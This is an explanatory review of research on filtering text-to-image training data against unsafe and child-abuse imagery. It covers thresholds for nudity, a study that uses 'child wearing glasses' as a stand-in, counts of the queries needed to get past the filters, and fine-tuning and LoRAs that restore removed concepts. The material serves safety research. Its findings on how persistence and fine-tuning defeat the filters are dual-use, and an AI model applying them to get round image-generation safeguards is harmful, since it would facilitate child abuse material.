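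Nudity allows the closest comparison. If the small dataset has the same mixture of categories as the original, about 335 of its 1,200 unsafe images show nudity. The table gives estimates made the same way for the other datasets built without repeating images, and the percentage of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe nudity.

| Images in the dataset | Nude images (estimate) | Share | Nudity in the output |
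|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 2.71% |
| 100,000 | 335 | 0.34% | 3.68% |
| 1 million | 3,400 | 0.34% | 3.70% |
| 7.94 million | 26,800 | 0.34% | 4.54% |
| 1 million | 26,800 | 2.7% | 5.73% |

The model trained on 335 nude images produced about a third more nudity than the clean model, and as much as the one trained on 3,400. This does not necessarily contradict a threshold of several hundred images, because the small dataset differs from the clean one in size as well as content. Its model also produced far more violence than the clean model, 8.64% compared with 4.98%, although the dataset had only about 170 violent images. Models trained on the two larger datasets with the same unsafe share produced less violence. With so few images to learn from, the model produced less varied pictures and apparently became more likely to produce some kinds of unsafe ones, for reasons unrelated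 to how many of those were in the dataset.

The researchers did not train a model on 100,000 clean images. Doing so would have shown how much of the increase was due to size. Their smallest clean dataset had 769,000 images, and its floor was no higher than the full-sized dataset's. The small model was also trained on each of its 335 nude images 256 times, or about 86,000 exposures in total. A web-scale model trained on each image three times would have only about 1,000 exposures to 335 such images.

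The rarest categories in the original collection come closer to the conditions of the threshold argument, because the dataset was large and training used each image only about three times. The collection had roughly 190 unsafe images of self-harm, 670 of criminal planning and 770 of disasters. None of these categories was measurably more common in the output than it was for the clean model. Self-harm made up 0.18% of the output, compared with 0.23% for the clean model. These results are consistent with a threshold of several hundred images, but also with the fitted curve and no threshold, since 800 unsafe images of all kinds in 8 million would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the unsafe output, a tenth of the sampling error.

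To build the 5% dataset, the researchers repeated the unsafe images until the categories were more evenly represented, so each of the roughly 190 self-harm images must have appeared around 200 times. Self-harm then rose to 0.82% of the output, more than four times its previous level, although the training data contained no new images of it. The other unsafe images were also more common and may have contributed. If the repetition was responsible, developers cannot determine whether a concept is safely rare just by counting distinct images, and copies that deduplication misses would matter as much as images that the filter misses.

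## Models trained without most images of children

Friedrich and colleagues could only infer that their cleanest model composed unsafe pictures from safe parts. Creţu and colleagues ran a more direct test, training image generators on data that included images of children and on data with most of those images removed. They then measured how much harder the filtering made it to generate a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for an abuse image. They published the study in December 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

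US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Such an image combines two concepts, a child and sexual conduct. If a developer deletes only CSAM, a model can still combine the two, as Kale and colleagues' models did with blonde hair and eyeglasses. To prevent this, the developer has to remove at least one of the concepts, which also removes the CSAM.

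Creţu and colleagues considered removing all images of people from the training data, as OpenAI had for GLIDE, but a model that can't draw people is far less useful than any commercial one. They wanted a narrower filter, and chose to remove images of children rather than sexual content because age is easier to define. Nobody had yet published a test of whether this kind of filtering worked.

### Four models and a harmless stand-in

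Researchers can't test this on real abuse images because even an unsuccessful attempt to generate child sexual abuse material is unlawful in the United States and several other jurisdictions, according to *Evaluation without Generation*. Creţu and colleagues therefore used "wearing glasses" as a stand-in for "sexually explicit conduct". They argue that glasses, like nudity, change a person's appearance and can affect whether viewers recognise a child.

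The researchers trained two models on CC3M and two on LAION-Face, the same collections they had used to test child detectors. In each pair, one model learned from the full collection and the other from a filtered version. The filtered versions still contained about 9,800 images of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. All four models used the design of Stable Diffusion 1 and its pretrained text encoder. The two models in each pair started from the same parameters and trained with the same settings, so their pictures often had matching backgrounds, clothes and poses, which made the effect of the filter easy to see.

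The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the generated pictures. Each person saw 12 pictures, all from the same experiment, so that comparisons between models would not influence the ratings. For each picture, they rated their confidence that it showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 (very confident that it did not) to 3 (very confident that it did), and estimated the age of the youngest person in it. Each picture received about five ratings on average, and a rating of 1 or higher counted as a success.

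### Counting attempts

A user who gets the wrong picture can simply try again, so Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts, or queries, that a user needs. Let r be the success rate of a single query (in this section r does not stand for recall). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n queries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty is the smallest n for which this is at least 0.95.

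Suppose one picture in four succeeds, so r = 0.25. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 94.4%. An eleventh attempt raises this to 95.8%, above the 95% threshold, so the difficulty is 11 queries. For small r, the difficulty is close to 3/r, for the same reason as in the rule of three. A success rate of 1% gives 299 queries, and 0.1% gives 2,995.

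Creţu and colleagues also describe what a secure model would require:

time to alter the model + time per picture × queries needed ≥ required delay

The researchers suggest a delay of 20 years, for example. Users of a closed-weight model usually can't alter it, so the first term is zero and the number of queries has to be very large. At ten seconds per picture, a 20-year delay would require a success rate below about one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, the researchers say altering it should take about as much effort as training a new one.

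### Twelve queries at most

The filter made the task harder, but not by much in absolute terms.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Queries needed after an automated search for better prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Average rated age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average rated age, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

According to a statement from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works, filtering adds up to about 10 queries (Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*). The unfiltered CC3M model therefore needed about two. By the formula, two queries correspond to a success rate of at least 78%, and 12 to a rate between 22% and 24%. The filter cut the success rate by roughly 70%. That would be a large improvement if each user made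 only one attempt, but someone who keeps trying needs only a few more minutes. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

The filter cut the share of CC3M images showing children by more than 90%, but the success rate fell by less than that.

The change in age was much more noticeable. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be 7.9 years older with CC3M and 7.3 years older with LAION-Face, after adjustment for differences in style and quality. The filter may have caught young children more reliably than teenagers, which would leave mostly teenagers to learn from. The models may also have drawn on what they had learned about adults.

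The query counts don't reflect this shift, because a picture of an apparent 16-year-old counts as a success just as one of a six-year-old does. If only pictures of younger children counted, the filter would look more effective. Creţu and colleagues measured age because it can matter to offenders and because some US states impose heavier penalties when the child is younger.

### What fine-tuning restored

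Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary images of children removed nearly all of the added difficulty. The CC3M model then needed one more query than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The generated children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, and raters were slightly less confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

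The researchers also tested personalisation, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model one person's likeness. They found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models in how confident raters were that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, or in how recognisable the child was. This comparison is less precise than the others because it used only 120 pictures and five raters, all from the research team. The team considered it unethical to show pictures of identifiable children to outside raters.

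Filtering failed here because the missing concept was easy to supply. Friedrich and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless pictures weakened the effect of filtering, although they were not trying to restore what the filter had removed.

### A cartoon character newer than the model

The filter missed thousands of children, so these results may only show that it was too weak. Creţu and colleagues therefore chose a concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen. Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon, was released in November 2022, a few months after the model, so the training data contained no images of it, as if a perfect filter had removed them. The model's text encoder was also older than the character.

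The researchers prompted the model with the name and 20 descriptions of the character, repeating each description five times, and never got a picture of Sprigatito. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, it could draw Sprigatito and combine it with glasses, which it did in more than 80 of 100 pictures. The name might have helped because it contains "gatito", Spanish for "small cat", but the model eventually did about equally well when the researchers taught it the character under a meaningless name.

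After about a hundred failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and at that rate a user would need about 100 queries. However, a character with a distinctive design is hard to draw by accident, so the true rate was probably much lower.

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence on complete removal. They kept only 131 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of them dogs and related animals. Models trained on all of ImageNet drew the 869 removed classes correctly 56% to 67% of the time, depending on the model's design. Models trained only on the kept classes did so 0% to 2% of the time.

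Both experiments indicate that a model can't draw a concept on request if it has seen no pictures of it and has nothing to build it from. A model trained on dogs has learned few parts it could use to draw a garbage truck, and the descriptions of Sprigatito weren't enough for Stable Diffusion to draw the character. Children are much harder to isolate as a concept, because even if a filter removed every image of a child, the model would still learn human bodies and faces from millions of pictures of adults. It might use these to produce something that viewers take for a child, but neither experiment tested this possibility.

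### Playgrounds, women and mothers

The filter had deleted about 27% of the images in each collection, including many that showed other things a developer would want to keep. To find out how this affected the models, Creţu and colleagues used them to generate 50 pictures for each of the words "playground", "woman" and "mother", and had people rate these too.

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at generating playgrounds, and raters' confidence that its pictures showed one fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss. The researchers suggest that the models differed because every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children, so the filter removed most images of playgrounds. More than half of the images in CC3M show no people, so enough images of empty playgrounds probably remained for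 the model to learn from.

For "woman", the filtered models were as likely as the unfiltered ones to produce a recognisable adult woman, but the filtered LAION-Face model more often produced images that looked like a painting or a doll instead of a photograph. The same happened with "mother" on LAION-Face.

Raters also judged the mothers to be older after filtering, by 12.5 years with CC3M and 8.8 years with LAION-Face. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby. The babies disappeared after filtering, as expected. Photographs of mothers with small children mostly show young women, so deleting those photographs leaves mainly pictures of older mothers. With CC3M, the filtered model became better at producing a recognisable adult woman for "mother", perhaps because it no longer had to draw the baby as well.

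Filters that wrongly deleted fewer harmless images helped only partly. With such a filter, the LAION-Face model no longer drew significantly older mothers or more stylised women, but the CC3M model became worse at drawing playgrounds and drew more stylised mothers. Some of the damage therefore comes from removing the images of children, so a more accurate detector would not prevent it.

A developer who looked only at CMMD, a standard quality score that compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones, would have missed most of this. The score changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, both for the CC3M model, where it became 3% and 5% worse. Creţu and colleagues expect models trained on larger collections to have less difficulty drawing playgrounds, since more pictures of them would survive the filter. They don't expect a larger collection to correct the age of the mothers,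 because a filter that removes young mothers more often than old ones distorts a large collection as much as a small one.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose a way to avoid such losses. Their model learns from both permitted and forbidden images, but stores what is specific to the forbidden concepts in a separate part of the network, which the developer can detach. With that part detached, the model drew almost none of the forbidden ImageNet classes and was more accurate on the permitted ones than a model trained only on permitted images. The method could in principle let a model learn about playgrounds from photographs of children. It would not help with CSAM, which developers are not allowed to use for training. The developer of an open-weight model would also have to delete the separate part before release.

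### Whether the results refute the threshold argument

A threshold of 400 images is within the range that Verma and colleagues found for faces and styles. After filtering, CC3M still had about 25 times that many images of children, and LAION-Face had about 1,300 times that many. By the argument from rarity, both filtered models should therefore have learned to draw children, and they did. The result counts against relying on current detectors, but it doesn't show that a better filter would fail.

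To leave only 400 images of children in CC3M, a filter would need a recall of about 99.75%. No detector in the benchmark came close, but people could check a collection of this size by hand. Training a model on the result would test the argument directly, especially if others were trained with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 images of children left. Creţu and colleagues trained no such series, so their results can't show whether the ability to draw children disappears suddenly or gradually as images are removed.

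Comparing the two collections gives only weak evidence about whether the number or the share of images matters, because LAION-Face also has noisier captions and far more faces than CC3M. LAION-Face had 53 times as many images of children left, but only about 3.5 times the share. The number of queries fell from 12 to 9, which corresponds to the success rate rising from about 23% to about 30%. Such a small change is easier to explain if the share matters, or if both models had already seen so many children that more made little difference.

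How the results apply to commercial models depends on whether the number of remaining images of children matters or their share of the training data. Creţu and colleagues argue that their CC3M figures are an upper limit on the difficulty, because the same filter would leave more images of children in a larger collection and a larger model would combine concepts better. The first reason holds only if the number matters. If the share matters, a larger collection filtered equally well would be about as safe as CC3M, except that a larger model would still combine concepts better.

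The tests with no training images of a concept partly support the argument for closed-weight models. They show that removing every image of a concept can stop prompts from producing it, at least when the model can't build that concept from others. They don't show that leaving a few hundred images has the same effect, because the results are consistent both with an ability that grows gradually from zero images and with one that appears only above a threshold.

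Kale and colleagues followed up their experiment with hair colour and eyeglasses by testing small numbers of images. They trained models on 4,000 portraits of people with one hair colour and no glasses, and between 64 and 4,000 portraits of people with glasses and other hair colours. About 0.1% of the generated pictures showed blondes wearing glasses when the training data included 750 portraits of people with glasses, and 1.5% did when it included 1,000. The difficulty on the query measure fell from about 3,000 attempts to 199.

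This apparent threshold largely depended on how the researchers generated the pictures. In a second test, with black hair and a more effective way of combining the two concepts, 64 portraits with glasses gave a success rate of 9%, and 250 gave 27%. At those rates, 32 and 10 queries respectively give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found something similar with coloured shapes: steering could produce combinations that prompts could not.

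Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may be effective, "though the bar is high". Their smallest number of pictures, 64, is well below every imitation threshold in Verma and colleagues' 2025 study. But those 64 pictures made up about 1.6% of the training data, a larger share than the pictures of children left in CC3M, and the models went through the data 700 times. A large model trained on billions of web images might learn nothing from 64 such pictures used a few times each. The researchers call for tests of how the threshold changes in larger models.

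For open-weight models, keeping a concept's training images below a threshold gives no protection against someone willing to fine-tune. The original training data contained no images of Sprigatito, but fine-tuning still taught the model to generate it. A better detector would not change this, since even a perfect filter can only reduce the number of images to zero.

### How far glasses can stand in for abuse images

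Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and that a model might be better at generating one than the other. Nearly all their images show faces, and the people in them are clothed. Adding glasses may be easier for a model than changing the whole body, in which case the query counts understate how well filtering works. The researchers can't check this because the test would be illegal.

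Another weakness of the stand-in is that some of the children left in the training data probably wore glasses, so the filtered models may have seen a few examples of the exact combination. The experiment by Kale and colleagues avoids this problem, since no training image showed both features.

The number of queries can also show that a defence is weak more easily than it can show that one is strong. If a dozen attempts are enough, the defence has clearly failed against a persistent user, but even if one method needs 10,000, another might need ten, and nobody can try every prompt. Offenders may also share costs or be willing to wait for days. However, the experiment tested filtering alone. With a closed-weight model, even a small increase in the number of attempts needed gives the company's other checks more chances to work. Creţu and colleagues did not measure how much filtering adds to such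 a system and list this as a question for further research.

### Work that followed in 2026

Kale and colleagues consider resistance to harmful fine-tuning one of the most pressing problems, because most AI-generated CSAM comes from open-source models. Some researchers have built models that lose their abilities when someone fine-tunes them for a blocked purpose. Developing this defence often requires training on the blocked material, which is illegal for CSAM.

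Removing the concept from a finished model has not worked well either. *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested several methods for making Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 forget concepts such as "child". The methods were significantly less effective for these concepts than for ordinary objects, and even less effective when prompts were more detailed.

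Filtering looks somewhat more effective for language models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, describe it as more resistant to later fine-tuning than removing knowledge from a finished model. They also strengthened filtering by actively suppressing the unwanted knowledge during training. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that removing information can by itself guarantee such resistance. The difference from image models may be partly that more is missing, since medical knowledge consists of many separate facts while a cartoon character has a single appearance.

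Other researchers try to detect harmful fine-tuning after it has happened. Users often share the result as a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves, and hosting sites need to check these files without generating illegal pictures. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, cite Creţu and colleagues for the point that fine-tuning can bring back what data curation removed. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 300 harmless add-ons on faces of children, youths or adults, and built a classifier that uses only the numbers in the file. It told the three groups apart with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

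Age is a stand-in here too, and an add-on trained on children's faces may be innocent. *Evaluation without Generation* tested its method more directly, on actual CSAM add-ons that the researchers accessed lawfully through authorised organisations. The method runs the model on random noise and records its internal responses without producing a picture. Both methods can help a site decide what to host, but they can't detect an add-on that its maker never uploads.
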